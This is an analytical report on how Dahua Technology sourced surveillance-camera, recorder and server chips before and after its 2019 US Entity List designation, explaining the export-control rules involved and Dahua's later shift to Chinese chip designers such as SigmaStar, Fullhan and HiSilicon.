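# Dahua Technology's chip supply after the 2019 US Entity List designation

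## Which chips Dahua needed and who supplied them before 2019

Dahua Technology is a Chinese manufacturer of video surveillance equipment based in Hangzhou. It sells cameras, recorders that store their footage and servers that search it, for uses ranging from shops to city-wide police systems. Fu Liquan and some former colleagues from a state electronics factory founded the company in 2001, at first to make digital video recorders. Dahua (2019) reported revenue of RMB 23.67 billion for 2018, up a quarter from 2017, with 36 percent from outside China. Dahua (2018) announced that the trade magazine *a&s* had ranked it second in the industry worldwide, but it was far behind Hikvision, also of Hangzhou. In 2017 Hikvision had 31.3 percent of the world market for surveillance cameras, Dahua 11.8 percent and Axis of Sweden 3.9 percent, according to *华为海思*, a broker's report on Huawei's chip business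 (Ouyang and Xu, 2019).

In October 2019 the United States put Dahua on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive items covered by US export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the list, gave its reason in the rule *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The rule covers twenty police bodies and eight companies, including Dahua and Hikvision. BIS held that all 28 were implicated in human rights abuses in Xinjiang, in China's northwest, during a campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It did not describe Dahua's part separately, though Dahua's entry includes two addresses in Urumqi, the regional capital. A few months earlier, *US Considers Sanctions Against Hikvision and Dahua*, by the surveillance trade publication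 IPVM, had put the two camera makers' combined government contracts in Xinjiang at more than $1.2 billion.

How much an Entity List designation can hurt a company depends on what the company has to buy and from whom. For Dahua, the purchases that matter are mostly chips.

### From the lens to the server

Light entering a camera falls on an image sensor, a chip that turns it into an electrical signal. The signal then goes to the camera's system on a chip, or SoC. This one chip cleans up the picture, compresses the video so that it will fit down a network cable, and sends it out. A Chinese broker's report, *安防行业快速发展，芯片厂商迎重要机遇* (2021), treats the SoC as the core component of surveillance equipment and gives it digitising, compression, encoding and decoding, storage and analysis as its jobs. Sensor and SoC usually come from different companies. In 2016, for example, OMNIVISION (2016) announced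 that its OV2718 sensor would work with the Hi3516C-V200, a camera SoC from Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon. (That pairing was a general product, not a Dahua one.)

The camera is connected by cable to a recorder, which has its own SoC to handle many video streams at once and write them to a hard drive. In older analog systems, the camera has only an image signal processor, and the main SoC is in a digital video recorder (DVR) (LeadLeo, 2024). In newer network systems, the camera and the network video recorder (NVR) each have an SoC.

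None of this requires the equipment to recognise anything. Recognition needs a neural network, which Dahua's products in the late 2010s ran either on a chip inside an AI camera or on a server that handled video from many cameras. The server used a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip built for large parallel calculations. Dahua's *Face Recognition Server* describes one of the smaller server models, which took in up to 30 channels of video and could process 8.5 million pictures a day. That is about 98 pictures a second, or roughly three a second from each of 30 cameras.

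The camera and recorder chips are smaller and cheaper than server GPUs, and far more companies could design competitive ones. John Honovich, who runs IPVM, told the NZ Herald that HiSilicon's chips were most common in cameras costing less than $200, and the SoC can only be a fraction of that price. A supply-chain source cited by TechNode called the chips relatively easy to make compared with smartphone processors, so older production processes will do. The market is also small. The 2021 broker's report put worldwide sales of surveillance SoCs at about RMB 3.1 billion in 2020, or some $450 million.

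### The suppliers on record

Camera makers rarely disclose whose SoC they use. IPVM's staff found out by opening cameras, and warned in *US Government Ban of Dahua, Hikvision, Huawei Takes Effect Now* (2019) that one manufacturer may use different SoCs in different models. The evidence is therefore reasonably firm on who supplied Dahua but weak on how many chips each company supplied.

HiSilicon is the best documented of Dahua's chip suppliers before 2019. Ouyang and Xu date its first breakthrough in surveillance chips to an order from Dahua in 2007, a year after it started work on them. The order was probably for recorder chips, since Dahua started out in recorders, but the report says only that the chips encoded and decoded video. By 2018 HiSilicon had an estimated 60 percent of the world market for surveillance camera chips, according to a figure from the brokerage Southwest Securities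 repeated by TechNode, which names Dahua and Hikvision as customers. IPVM opened a camera from a Honeywell line that Dahua manufactured and found a HiSilicon chip inside. Surfaro, in *Impact Expected From Commerce Department’s Rules on Largest Chinese Video Surveillance*, wrote that higher-end Hikvision and Dahua cameras commonly used a Huawei AI chipset that could locate 256 faces in a single frame. Nobody has published the proportion of Dahua's cameras that used HiSilicon chips.

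The American alternative was Ambarella, a Silicon Valley chip designer. Marketplace's *Chinese surveillance companies on U.S. blacklist still using Silicon Valley components* (2019) identifies it as a supplier of both Hikvision and Dahua. The Motley Fool's *Ambarella’s Investors Shouldn’t Be Surprised by Its Latest Crisis in China* (2019) reports an estimate by the investment bank Needham that the two accounted for about half of Ambarella's revenue from professional security cameras. We can infer very little from this figure about how much Dahua needed Ambarella, because it measures Ambarella's dependence on its Chinese customers and combines Dahua with a rival nearly three times its size in cameras.

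Dahua used Intel chips in recorders, face recognition servers and cameras. IPVM reported in 2019 that Dahua's network video recorders used Intel processors, without giving models. This was probably true only of the larger recorders, since cheap SoCs are made for ordinary ones. Intel's Xeon processors ran the face recognition servers. In 2017 Dahua's American arm announced that it was putting the Myriad 2, a chip from the Intel company Movidius, into selected cameras for jobs such as crowd monitoring, facial recognition and people counting, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Intel Movidius Helps Bring Artificial Intelligence to Video Surveillance Cameras*. A Movidius executive told Security World Market that the chip ran deep neural networks on less than a watt, which was low enough for use inside a camera, and the article describes a two-megapixel Dahua box camera that used it.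 IPVM also listed Movidius chips in Dahua's people-counting cameras. This is consistent with Dahua's *3MP Dual-sensor StereoVision People Counting Camera*, which mentions a "Vision Processor Unit" without naming its maker.

Nvidia's role as a supplier to Dahua is well documented only for servers. In March 2017 Dahua and Nvidia launched Deep Sense, a server that used Nvidia's Tesla P4 GPU to analyse up to 192 channels of video. The same GPU is in the face recognition server above and in a bigger one. Dahua's *DHI-IVS-F7500-P Face Recognition Server* (2018) lists the bigger server as having up to two Xeon processors, a P4 rated at up to 22 trillion integer operations a second, up to 100 channels of face recognition and a fixed database of 20 million faces. It is unknown how many of these servers Dahua sold or what hardware it used to train its recognition software. The P4 is weak evidence about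 the training hardware because it was made to run networks that had already been trained; TOP500 considered another Nvidia GPU, the P100, the standard choice for training. The Jetson platform and the DGX-1 supercomputer also appear on lists of Nvidia products used in Chinese surveillance, but IPVM attributes those two to Hikvision.

Dahua's recorders also needed hard drives, which are not chips. IPVM found Western Digital's Purple drives in Dahua's DVRs and reported that Dahua used Seagate's SkyHawk drives too. Western Digital and Seagate are both American companies.

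### Two senses of dependence

A company's dependence on a country can mean the share of its parts, by cost, that it buys there, or it can mean that the company has no usable replacement for those parts. A company can easily be dependent in one sense but not the other. A manufacturer might spend 2 percent of its budget on an American part and have to stop production without it, or spend half its budget in America and be able to switch suppliers within months.

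Hu and Liu (2019), in *库存保障短期无虞，自主可控加速*, a broker's note from the day after the listing took effect, estimated that North American parts made up only about 10 percent of Dahua's component costs. They also reported that most of the affected parts had substitutes, that Dahua had redesigned some products around the gaps, and that it was stockpiling what it could not replace. These claims call for some caution, because both camera makers had told investors on calls on October 9 that American parts were a small share of their purchases (Geng and Chen, 2019, *短期影响有限，长期成长无忧*), and both had strong reason to sound calm while their shares were at risk. Still, the low figure is plausible, since a Chinese company led the market for the type of chip Dahua used most.

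Dahua did not break the 10 percent down by component. The table therefore infers the shares from the products described above.

| Component | Suppliers on record | Share from American firms | Usable replacement in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera SoC | HiSilicon, Ambarella | Probably small | Yes, from competing suppliers |
| AI chip inside the camera | Intel Movidius, Huawei | Unknown; Movidius in selected models | Yes, for at least some cameras |
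| Recorder processor | Intel, probably HiSilicon | Unknown | Likely for ordinary recorders, doubtful for large ones |
| Hard drive | Western Digital, Seagate | Probably very large | Few; Toshiba of Japan was the only other big maker |
| Server processor | Intel | All, in the models documented | Poor |
| Server GPU | Nvidia | All, in the models documented | Poor |

Hanwha's switch away from HiSilicon gives a rough idea of how hard it was to replace camera SoCs, although Hanwha was replacing Chinese chips rather than American ones. The South Korean camera maker used HiSilicon chips in about a quarter of its network cameras. Honovich (2019), in *Hanwha is Dropping Huawei Hisilicon from All Their Products*, reported in June 2019 that Hanwha expected to have moved 97 percent of those cameras to Ambarella's chips and its own by the end of the year, and the rest by the following spring. These were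 only plans, and Hanwha had the advantage of designing SoCs itself, but they suggest that replacement would take months rather than years. Before the listing, IPVM similarly thought that Dahua and Hikvision were unlikely to come as near to shutting down as the telecoms firm ZTE had in 2018, because network cameras could generally be made without core American parts.

Server chips were harder to replace, although Huawei had candidates. Ouyang and Xu describe HiSilicon's Ascend 310, a 2018 AI chip with city surveillance among its intended uses, and its Kunpeng server processors, which before 2019 had appeared only on evaluation boards and in a few of Huawei's own servers. Neither had a record close to that of the Nvidia and Intel parts Dahua was already shipping. Chinese security specialists saw similar weak points, according to the Georgetown University analyst Dahlia Peterson in Marketplace.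 They singled out Intel, Nvidia, Western Digital and Seagate, but no maker of camera SoCs. Hikvision told investors that it relied very little on the United States for specialised parts such as lenses and main camera chips, and rather more for general-purpose chips. Dahua has not publicly given the same breakdown, but its products suggest a similar pattern.

All of these estimates correctly count HiSilicon as a Chinese supplier, but the share measure is misleading because HiSilicon was a fabless designer, which means it paid a foundry (a factory that makes other companies' designs) to produce its chips. Ouyang and Xu say that TSMC of Taiwan, which relied on American equipment, made HiSilicon's phone and server processors, but they do not say who made its camera chips. The United States put HiSilicon's parent, Huawei, on the Entity List in May 2019, five months before Dahua, and extended its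 rules to HiSilicon's foundry in 2020.

Washington was pursuing the company over telecoms networks, and cameras had little to do with that dispute. Camera chips made up perhaps 5 percent of HiSilicon's $7.6 billion in sales in 2018. The NZ Herald called cameras a major source of those sales, but this can hardly be right if the entire market for surveillance SoCs was worth about $450 million two years later. Even so, HiSilicon's chips may have been in most of Dahua's cameras. If Dahua bought its SoCs in the same proportions as the rest of the market, about six in ten came from HiSilicon. Its largest exposure to US restrictions would then have been through this Shenzhen supplier, which the 10 percent figure leaves out.

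## What the Entity List rule stopped and what it let through

The rule that put Dahua on the Entity List, published in the Federal Register as 84 FR 54002, took effect on October 9, 2019. It required a licence for one class of goods, much narrower than "American technology", and did not ban all chip sales to Dahua. Ambarella expected to keep shipping most of what it sold Dahua and Hikvision, and a year later it was taking orders from Dahua for AI chips.

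### What the rule required

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add a party, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

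From October 9, anyone sending Dahua an item covered by the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This applied whether Dahua was the purchaser, the end user or a recipient along the way, so it could not legally avoid the rule by buying through a trading company. BIS also withdrew the licence exceptions, which let many routine exports go ahead without an application. Goods already on a carrier bound for the port of export could still be shipped.

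The licence requirement applied regardless of how sensitive an item was. The law firm WSGR told clients the day before the rule took effect that the involvement of a listed party triggers the requirement. An American-made power connector therefore needed a licence just as an American-made AI processor did. Software updates and bug fixes for products Dahua already owned also needed one, although the regulations exclude software that its maker has openly published.

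BIS reviews most applications to supply Dahua under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. It promised case-by-case review only for a short list of goods, such as equipment for protection against chemical or biological agents, and that list includes no camera chips or processors. For a chip supplier, needing a licence was therefore close to a ban, so its ability to keep selling to Dahua depended almost entirely on whether its chips were subject to the EAR.

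Dahua notes in an undated statement on its American website that the listing restricts its sourcing of American parts but still allows US businesses to buy from it. The company says it has plans to avoid supply disruptions but gives no details.

### Which goods are subject to the EAR

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines what is subject to the EAR. Anything physically in the United States is covered, even if it is only passing through, and so is anything of US origin, wherever it is. Foreign-made goods are normally exempt, but they are covered if they contain too much American content or are the product of certain American technology, software or equipment.

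The de minimis rule deals with content. For China the threshold is 25 percent of the product's value. Suppose a Taiwanese company builds a video recorder worth $400 and fits it with a controlled American processor that cost $80. The American share is 80/400, or 20 percent, so the company can send the recorder to Dahua without a licence. If the processor cost $120, the share would be 30 percent and the recorder would need one. At exactly $100 it would still be exempt, because the rule exempts 25 percent or less. (For a few countries, including Iran, the threshold is 10 percent and even the $80 processor would be too much. Some goods, such as certain very powerful computers, have no threshold at all.)

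This applies only to the finished recorder. Anyone who ships the same American-made processor to Dahua by itself needs a licence, whatever the processor's price.

The rule allows more American content than the 25 percent threshold suggests because of how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts it. Only "controlled" content counts, which generally means parts that would need a licence to go to the destination country by themselves. Many ordinary commercial parts can go to China without a licence, so they usually add nothing to the total. Parts that do count are valued at their market price where the product is made, which is normally what the manufacturer paid. BIS does not treat technology or source code used to design or produce a product as part of that product. If engineers in California designed a chip and a foundry in Asia made it, the design work would add nothing to the total,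 even if it accounted for all of the chip's value.

A foreign direct product rule can restrict a foreign-made product regardless of how much American content it contains, because the rule depends on how the product was made. The product must come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does, and it must usually be of a specified type. It must also be going to a specified country, user or use. BIS has several of these rules and can make each as broad or narrow as it chooses. In 2019 the main one for China applied only to products under national security controls, and ordinary camera chips generally were not.

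### A chip designed in California and made in Asia

Ambarella designs chips but does not manufacture them. A chip made for it by a foundry in Asia was not of US origin and never entered the United States, since Ambarella's only warehouse was in Hong Kong. The chip's American content under the de minimis rule was at or near zero, and the 2019 foreign direct product rule did not apply if it was an ordinary camera chip. Ambarella could therefore sell such a chip to Dahua without a US export license.

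Ambarella (2019) came to the same conclusion in a notice to investors that October. It expected the listing to hurt its sales of US-produced SoCs to the listed companies, but it planned on continuing to ship foreign-produced ones, which brought in most of its revenue from those customers and included its new computer vision chips for AI cameras. It left its financial guidance unchanged. This was Ambarella's reading of the law, not a BIS ruling, but a publicly traded company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors, and Ambarella's later sales were consistent with the notice.

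The notice covers chips but does not mention software. A camera maker can do little with an SoC without the software to program it, and American-origin software is subject to the EAR when a supplier sends it separately from the chip. How Ambarella dealt with this is unclear.

The two Chinese customers had meanwhile been stockpiling chips. Ambarella's *AMBA Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2020) estimates that two professional camera makers in China brought forward about $10 million of purchases into the financial year that ended in January 2020. The prepared remarks do not name them, but the chief executive, Fermi Wang, talked about Dahua and Hikvision when he answered a question about them. Some of the buying may have come after the listing, since that financial year includes the four months or so that followed it. Some probably came earlier, because IPVM interpreted an inventory build-up that Ambarella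 had mentioned as a sign that Hikvision was preparing for possible sanctions.

Sales to the two customers then fell to a mid-single-digit percentage of Ambarella's $56.1 million revenue in the quarter to October 2020, or very roughly $3 million combined. Ambarella said both were still using up their stocks of video processors, and it expected that quarter to be the low point. The fall is therefore poor evidence that the Entity List was blocking sales, though the threat of controls may well have shifted these purchases from one year to another.

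On the same call, in November 2020, Ambarella announced that Dahua had ordered its CVflow computer vision chips, with the first orders due to ship by the end of January. The 2020 US rules against Huawei had cut into HiSilicon's production, and Chinese camera makers, worried about supply from their existing domestic suppliers, were looking at other designs. US restrictions on Huawei had therefore led Dahua, which was itself on the Entity List, to buy computer vision chips from an American designer. Ambarella's AI chips sold for about twice as much as its other chips. Wang expected strong demand for them from Dahua and flat demand for ordinary video processors. He had no comparable design win at Hikvision to announce.

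It is hard to say how large this business became. IPVM reported, probably some time after these orders, that Ambarella said both Dahua and Hikvision had become reluctant to use American suppliers and were pursuing SoC makers outside the United States. Dahua had strong reason to do so, because its right to buy the chips depended on a gap in the rules that BIS could close at any time.

### How BIS closed the gap for Dahua

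The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap for Dahua in October 2022, in a long rule mostly about supercomputers and advanced chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) attached a new marking, footnote 4, to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a different group from the 28 listed in 2019. The marking applies to Dahua but not to Hikvision. BIS explained it mainly by citing supercomputing and military modernisation, though it also mentioned AI surveillance as a concern. It gave no separate reason for treating the two camera makers differently.

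Footnote 4 brings a much wider foreign direct product rule, which took effect for Dahua on October 21, 2022. It can cover foreign-made items that are not sensitive in themselves. The item must be made directly from American technology or software in any of a long list of electronics, computing and telecommunications categories, or come from a plant whose essential equipment was itself made that way. The supplier must also know that Dahua is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into a part or piece of equipment that Dahua makes, buys or orders.

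The rules now cover an Ambarella chip both because it is designed in California and because of the equipment the foundry uses to make it. BIS explained that the older approach had failed because many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, and conventional controls would not effectively limit them. Many camera chips based on American technology are also made abroad, so conventional controls would not effectively limit those either.

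The table shows how the change affects four typical supplies to Dahua, assuming that none is under national security controls and that the two made abroad by American companies never pass through the United States.

| Supply to Dahua | October 2019 rule | Since October 21, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip made in the United States | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chip designed in California, made in Asia | Usually no licence | Licence needed |
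| Hard drive made in Asia by an American company | Usually no licence | Licence needed if it was made with listed American technology or equipment |
| Chip designed in China, made in a foundry with American equipment | No licence | Licence needed, on paper |

The rule reaches furthest in the last row, where it applies to transfers inside China. A Chinese foundry with American machines could need the US government's permission to make a chip for a Chinese camera company, but BIS has far less power over such a foundry than over an American company like Ambarella.

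IPVM reported that Ambarella had confirmed it was no longer selling to Dahua. The report came shortly after a November 2022 report about hard drives, so it dates from that month or soon after. Ambarella almost certainly stopped because of the October rule. IPVM grouped it with two drive makers that had stopped because of the new controls, and Ambarella warned investors in its filing for the quarter to October 31, 2022 that its ability to sell to "certain China customers has been restricted". The filing's summary of risks does not name the customers. It is unclear how much business Ambarella still had with Dahua by then, since Dahua had already been looking for other suppliers.

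### Hard drives, Intel and Nvidia

In May 2019 IPVM expected a listing to bar all the sales to Dahua that it had documented from Intel, Nvidia, Western Digital and Seagate. It later found that Seagate and Western Digital had knowingly kept supplying Dahua with hard drives for years after the listing, and stopped only after the October 2022 rule. The likely explanation, as with Ambarella's chips, is that both companies make most of their drives in Asia. The 2019 rule apparently didn't stop sales of hard drives, one of the products for which Dahua depended most on American companies.

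After the cut-off, IPVM noticed a Dahua camera kit that still came with two terabytes of storage. The storage could have come from old stock, resellers or Toshiba, so the kit is weak evidence that either company broke the rule.

Drive makers had reason to take a foreign direct product rule seriously. In April 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a $300 million penalty against Seagate, the largest standalone administrative penalty in the agency's history, for alleged violations in selling hard drives to Huawei, which has been under a similar rule since 2020 (*BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC*, 2023). The case did not concern Dahua, but it shows that BIS was willing to enforce such a rule over ordinary parts like hard drives.

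After 2019, any processor that Intel made in the United States needed a licence to be sold to Dahua. Nvidia has its GPUs made largely in Taiwan, so the less powerful ones were in much the same position as Ambarella's chips and may have stayed outside the rule until October 2022. It is unclear how many chips either company went on selling to Dahua, directly or through distributors and server makers.

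It is also unclear whether BIS licensed anyone to supply Dahua. The presumption of denial suggests that it granted few licences, if any. BIS normally keeps individual applications confidential, so there would be little public record of approvals or refusals.

### Advanced chips, subsidiaries and rented computing

The October 2022 rule also introduced controls on advanced chips for all buyers in China. These controls matter less than footnote 4 for the products Dahua is known to have sold. They originally covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure that multiplies trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation, and could exchange data with other chips very quickly. The Nvidia P4 in Dahua's servers scores 176 (22 trillion operations a second times eight bits). The controls are more likely to affect Dahua when it trains large recognition models, for which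 it would want far more powerful hardware. BIS has since revised the thresholds, but even if it loosened them for China in general, Dahua's suppliers would still need licences because of the Entity List.

Dahua's 2019 entry consists of one company name and four addresses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to treat a separately incorporated subsidiary as outside its parent's listing, though a supplier was supposed to ask whether the goods would end up with the parent. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but in November 2025 it suspended the change until November 9, 2026. The published regulations still contained the 50 percent wording in August 2026, including in the provision that covers footnote 4. Unless BIS has extended the suspension, companies at least half owned by Dahua now face the same licence requirements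 as Dahua.

The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. This could limit Dahua if it rents foreign servers to train its software, but whether it does is unknown. The rule doesn't affect the supply of camera and recorder chips, which have to be inside the product.

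## How Dahua moved to Chinese chips and its own designs

HiSilicon, a Chinese company, was probably already Dahua's largest chip supplier when the United States put Dahua on the Entity List. Within a year, HiSilicon had lost its foreign foundry because of American rules aimed at its parent, Huawei. Buying from a Chinese company was therefore not enough to protect Dahua. How well a replacement chip protects Dahua depends on who designs the chip, who makes it and what tools they use.

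### Four depths of substitution

Substitution means replacing a restricted chip with one the restriction does not reach. It can go to four depths:

1. A new supplier: Dahua switches to a company whose chips fall outside the rule. That company can be Taiwanese, Korean or even American.
2. A Chinese design: a Chinese company designs the chip, but a foreign foundry may make it.
3. A Chinese foundry: a factory in mainland China makes the Chinese design, usually with some foreign machines.
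4. Chinese tools: the design software and the factory's equipment are Chinese as well.

Each deeper level of substitution removes one way for the US government to interrupt Dahua's chip supply. If Dahua has only changed supplier, the government can restrict the new supplier. If the chip design is Chinese, the government can still restrict the foundry. If the foundry is Chinese too, the government can restrict its machines, spare parts and software, but it has little left to restrict once those are also Chinese.

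A chip that a Shanghai company designs with American software and a Taiwanese foundry makes is hard to classify. On this scale it counts only as a Chinese design. It protects Dahua well if an American chip company stops selling to it, but poorly if the US government widens its rules, because the foundry and the software company both have strong reason to obey. Most of the chips that replaced HiSilicon's seem to be of this kind.

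### How HiSilicon lost its foundry

In May 2020 BIS changed the foreign direct product rule for Huawei and its listed affiliates, including HiSilicon. A foundry outside the United States needed a licence to send them chips they had designed if it made the chips with certain American equipment or software. Foundries had until mid-September to deliver chips already in production. In August BIS extended the rule to other companies' chips so that Huawei could not buy similar ones instead. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei when the September deadline passed.

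HiSilicon had been a Chinese design in the sense above, and the United States stopped its production one level down, at the foundry.

The rule did not stop HiSilicon from selling chips it already had, and Dahua could keep using any it had bought. The size of Dahua's stockpile is unclear. Southwest Securities put HiSilicon's share of the surveillance camera chip market at 60 percent for 2018. By 2021 the share was down to 3.9 percent, according to a figure from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan cited by TechNode. The two estimates come from different firms, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but differences in method could not plausibly explain most of it. The 3.9 percent covers only chips sold in 2021, so it would not include any that Dahua stored in 2020 and built into cameras in 2021.

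A stockpile mainly gives a camera maker time to redesign its products. The company has to test a new SoC, adapt its software and build the chip into a product, which takes months. Foundries also need three to five months to make wafers for SigmaStar, one of the companies that took over much of the market, and packaging and testing add another three to nine weeks. A camera maker that started looking for a new chip only when its stock ran low would probably have run out.

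Camera makers were also looking for replacements during the worldwide chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when foundries had little spare capacity, so it is hard to tell how much of any shortage at Dahua was due to the Huawei rules. Dahua responded in part by ordering Ambarella's AI chips in late 2020.

### SigmaStar and Fullhan

Other Chinese chip designers gained the most from HiSilicon's fall. According to Frost & Sullivan, SigmaStar, founded in Xiamen in 2017, had 41.2 percent of world shipments of AI camera and recorder chips for security in 2024, or about 57 million of 137.3 million chips. Its managers came largely from companies that made television chips. It started large-scale production of camera chips with its own AI processor in 2020, as HiSilicon was losing its foundry.

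Shanghai-based Fullhan earned $201.7 million from smart vision processing chips in 2025, which was 18.6 percent of world revenue and the second-largest share. (This can't be added to SigmaStar's share, which is based on the number of chips rather than revenue and covers a differently defined market.) In 2024 Fullhan ranked first with 21.3 percent, and the top three companies together had 56 percent. Camera makers can now choose from several large suppliers, whereas in 2018 one company had most of the market.

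Neither company's market share shows that Dahua is a customer, though other evidence suggests that Dahua may use SigmaStar's chips. SigmaStar says its customers include most of the world's ten largest security brands, and acknowledges that some companies on the Entity List buy its chips through distributors. Dahua fits both descriptions, but so does Hikvision.

A legal opinion is weak evidence that Dahua is not a SigmaStar customer. SigmaStar's American lawyers concluded that the chips it supplies to companies on the Entity List fall outside the foreign direct product rules. Yet some of SigmaStar's design software is in export category 3D991, which is covered by the wider rule that has applied to Dahua, but not to Hikvision, since October 2022. SigmaStar's Taiwanese foundries probably also have equipment that brings their chips under that rule. The lawyers' conclusion therefore makes more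 sense if the customers are companies like Hikvision. But Dahua could still be a customer, because the lawyers may have read the rule narrowly or known facts about the software that would change the answer.

Fullhan's largest customer, which accounted for 56.3 percent of its revenue in 2025, is almost certainly Hikvision. The customer is a video security company headquartered in Hangzhou and listed in Shenzhen, a description that fits both Dahua and Hikvision. However, the investor Gong Hongjia, who is well known as an early backer of Hikvision, owns about 10.5 percent of the customer, and his wife belongs to Fullhan's largest shareholder group.

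None of Fullhan's five largest customers in 2025 looks like Dahua, and the fifth-largest spent RMB 33.2 million (a little under $5 million), so any direct purchases by Dahua must have been smaller than that. Dahua could have bought more through distributors, which accounted for RMB 454.4 million of Fullhan's sales, although Fullhan uses them mainly to reach small and medium-sized customers.

Both companies depend heavily on Taiwan for production. SigmaStar's two biggest suppliers in 2025 were Taiwanese chip manufacturers, from which it bought RMB 860 million of wafers, 44 percent of its total purchases. It advertises a "dual track" supply chain, in which customers who care about the country of origin can have their chips made by a mainland foundry. But no mainland foundry was among its five largest suppliers in 2023, 2024 or 2025, so any one of them received at most RMB 155 million in 2025,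 about 8 percent of SigmaStar's purchases.

Fullhan does use a Shanghai foundry, and its spending there gives a rough measure of whether production is moving to China. In 2023 it spent RMB 386 million at its main Taiwanese foundry and RMB 109 million at the Shanghai one, or 22 percent of the combined total. By 2025 it was spending RMB 595 million and RMB 137 million, and the Shanghai share had fallen to 19 percent because spending in Taiwan had grown faster. Fullhan's customers evidently did not force it to move production to China, even though the largest of them is on the Entity List.

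Chip design software is another weak point. In May 2025 several leading American suppliers said BIS had told them to stop supplying it to China, and in July they said BIS had withdrawn the instruction. SigmaStar, which buys some of its software from American companies, reported no interruption. It expects that it could find alternatives, but the episode was too short to test this.

### HiSilicon's return

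HiSilicon resumed shipping newly made surveillance chips in 2023, according to a Reuters report that TechNode summarised that September. Some of the customers were Chinese, but it is unclear whether Dahua was among them. An industry source expected HiSilicon's return to disrupt the market.

We have firmer evidence that the new chips reached finished products. In October 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter that contained the Hi3516CV610, a HiSilicon SoC with a built-in AI processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule*. Neither is a Dahua surveillance camera, but the chip is also intended for surveillance.

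It is less certain how far HiSilicon has recovered. RFID世界网's *海思甩出Hi3516CV710新牌* (2026), an unsigned article on a Chinese trade site, says HiSilicon won back a visible share of the market that year and returned to the supply chains of several leading customers, which it does not name. Its explanation is plausible: memory and camera SoCs were scarce and expensive in 2026, and HiSilicon was better able to deliver. Fullhan's falling share in 2025 might be an early sign of HiSilicon's recovery, although Fullhan attributes its lower direct sales to a major customer using up its stock and to a shift to cheaper chips.

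The same article describes HiSilicon's next camera chip, the Hi3516CV710, which the company exhibited at a security fair in Beijing. Industry insiders say it can perform about 1.6 trillion AI operations a second, compared with roughly 1 trillion for the CV610, and HiSilicon advertises a standby monitoring mode that uses 30 milliwatts. In November 2026 the chip was still only an exhibit, and RFID世界网 cautions that many chips look good at fairs and then fail because of software or supply problems.

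HiSilicon's new chips very probably replace more foreign technology than any other chips available to Dahua. A mainland foundry presumably makes them, since HiSilicon still cannot legally use TSMC without a licence and TechNode calls the chips Chinese-made. It is doubtful whether the substitution extends to the design software and manufacturing machines behind them. Huawei announced in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed design software for chips at 14 nanometres and above, which could cover many camera chips, but mainland foundries still rely on foreign machines.

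### Dahua's own chips

Dahua was designing chips well before 2019. In 2012 it introduced HDCVI, a method of sending high-definition video over the coaxial cables of older analog systems. A chip in the camera prepares the video for the cable, and a chip in the recorder recovers it. Dahua sold HDCVI cameras and recorders for years, but the number of chips and the foundry that made them are unclear.

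HDCVI shows that Dahua could get its own design into products. But it came seven years before the listing and does a different job from a network camera's SoC, so it isn't evidence that Dahua replaced American chips after the listing. Dahua has also run a chip research institute, but it is unclear which of the institute's designs, if any, reached customers.

The largest part of Dahua's chip design work that we can identify was at a subsidiary, Zhejiang Huatu Weixin (华图微芯). On April 28, 2020, within seven months of the listing, Dahua signed a framework agreement to sell the whole company to four investment partnerships, according to 格隆匯's *大華股份(002236.SZ):擬轉讓華圖微芯100%股權*, a financial news report. Huatu Weixin and its own subsidiaries designed SoCs and mixed-signal chips, which handle both analog and digital signals. HDCVI needs mixed-signal chips, so Huatu Weixin may have designed them, but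 this is a guess.

The parties provisionally valued the company at RMB 1.2 billion. This suggests investors saw it as more than a small design team, though the valuation is weak evidence of how many chips it sells.

In a July 2020 notice, Dahua announced the formal sale agreement and added five buyers (four partnerships and one individual). They were to pay in cash in three instalments, and Dahua had already received a deposit of RMB 60 million. Stock exchange rules classed the sale as a related-party transaction, which means at least one buyer had ties to Dahua. The framework agreement also allowed government industrial funds to take part.

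Dahua said it sold Huatu Weixin to concentrate on its main business. It may also have wanted to make the chip designer easier to supply. Chip designers need foreign foundries and American software, and suppliers may be warier of one owned by a company on the Entity List. After the sale, a rule that extends the listing to majority-owned subsidiaries would also no longer cover Huatu Weixin through Dahua. Dahua has not mentioned this motive, and the sale would make commercial sense without it.

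Huatu Weixin seems to have stayed outside the Dahua group. In September 2025 Dahua gave the FCC a list of 129 associated companies, included in the FCC's *National Security Advisory No. 2025-01* (2025), and none is called Huatu. This is only modest evidence, because the company could be listed under a new name. If Dahua still uses Huatu Weixin's chips, it is buying them from an outside supplier with old ties to Dahua.

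The table places the main camera and recorder chips on the scale.

| Chip | Depth reached | Evidence that Dahua used it after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Ambarella AI chips, 2020 | New supplier at most; American design | Ambarella announced orders |
| HiSilicon chips from before the 2020 cut-off | Chinese design | Likely, from stock; quantity unknown |
| SigmaStar | Chinese design, mostly Taiwanese production | Suggestive but unconfirmed |
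| Fullhan | Chinese design, some production in Shanghai | Small direct purchases at most; distributor sales unknown |
| HiSilicon since 2023 | Chinese foundry, very probably | Unconfirmed; Dahua was an earlier customer |
| Dahua's HDCVI chips | Chinese design; foundry unknown | Probable; the products predate the listing |
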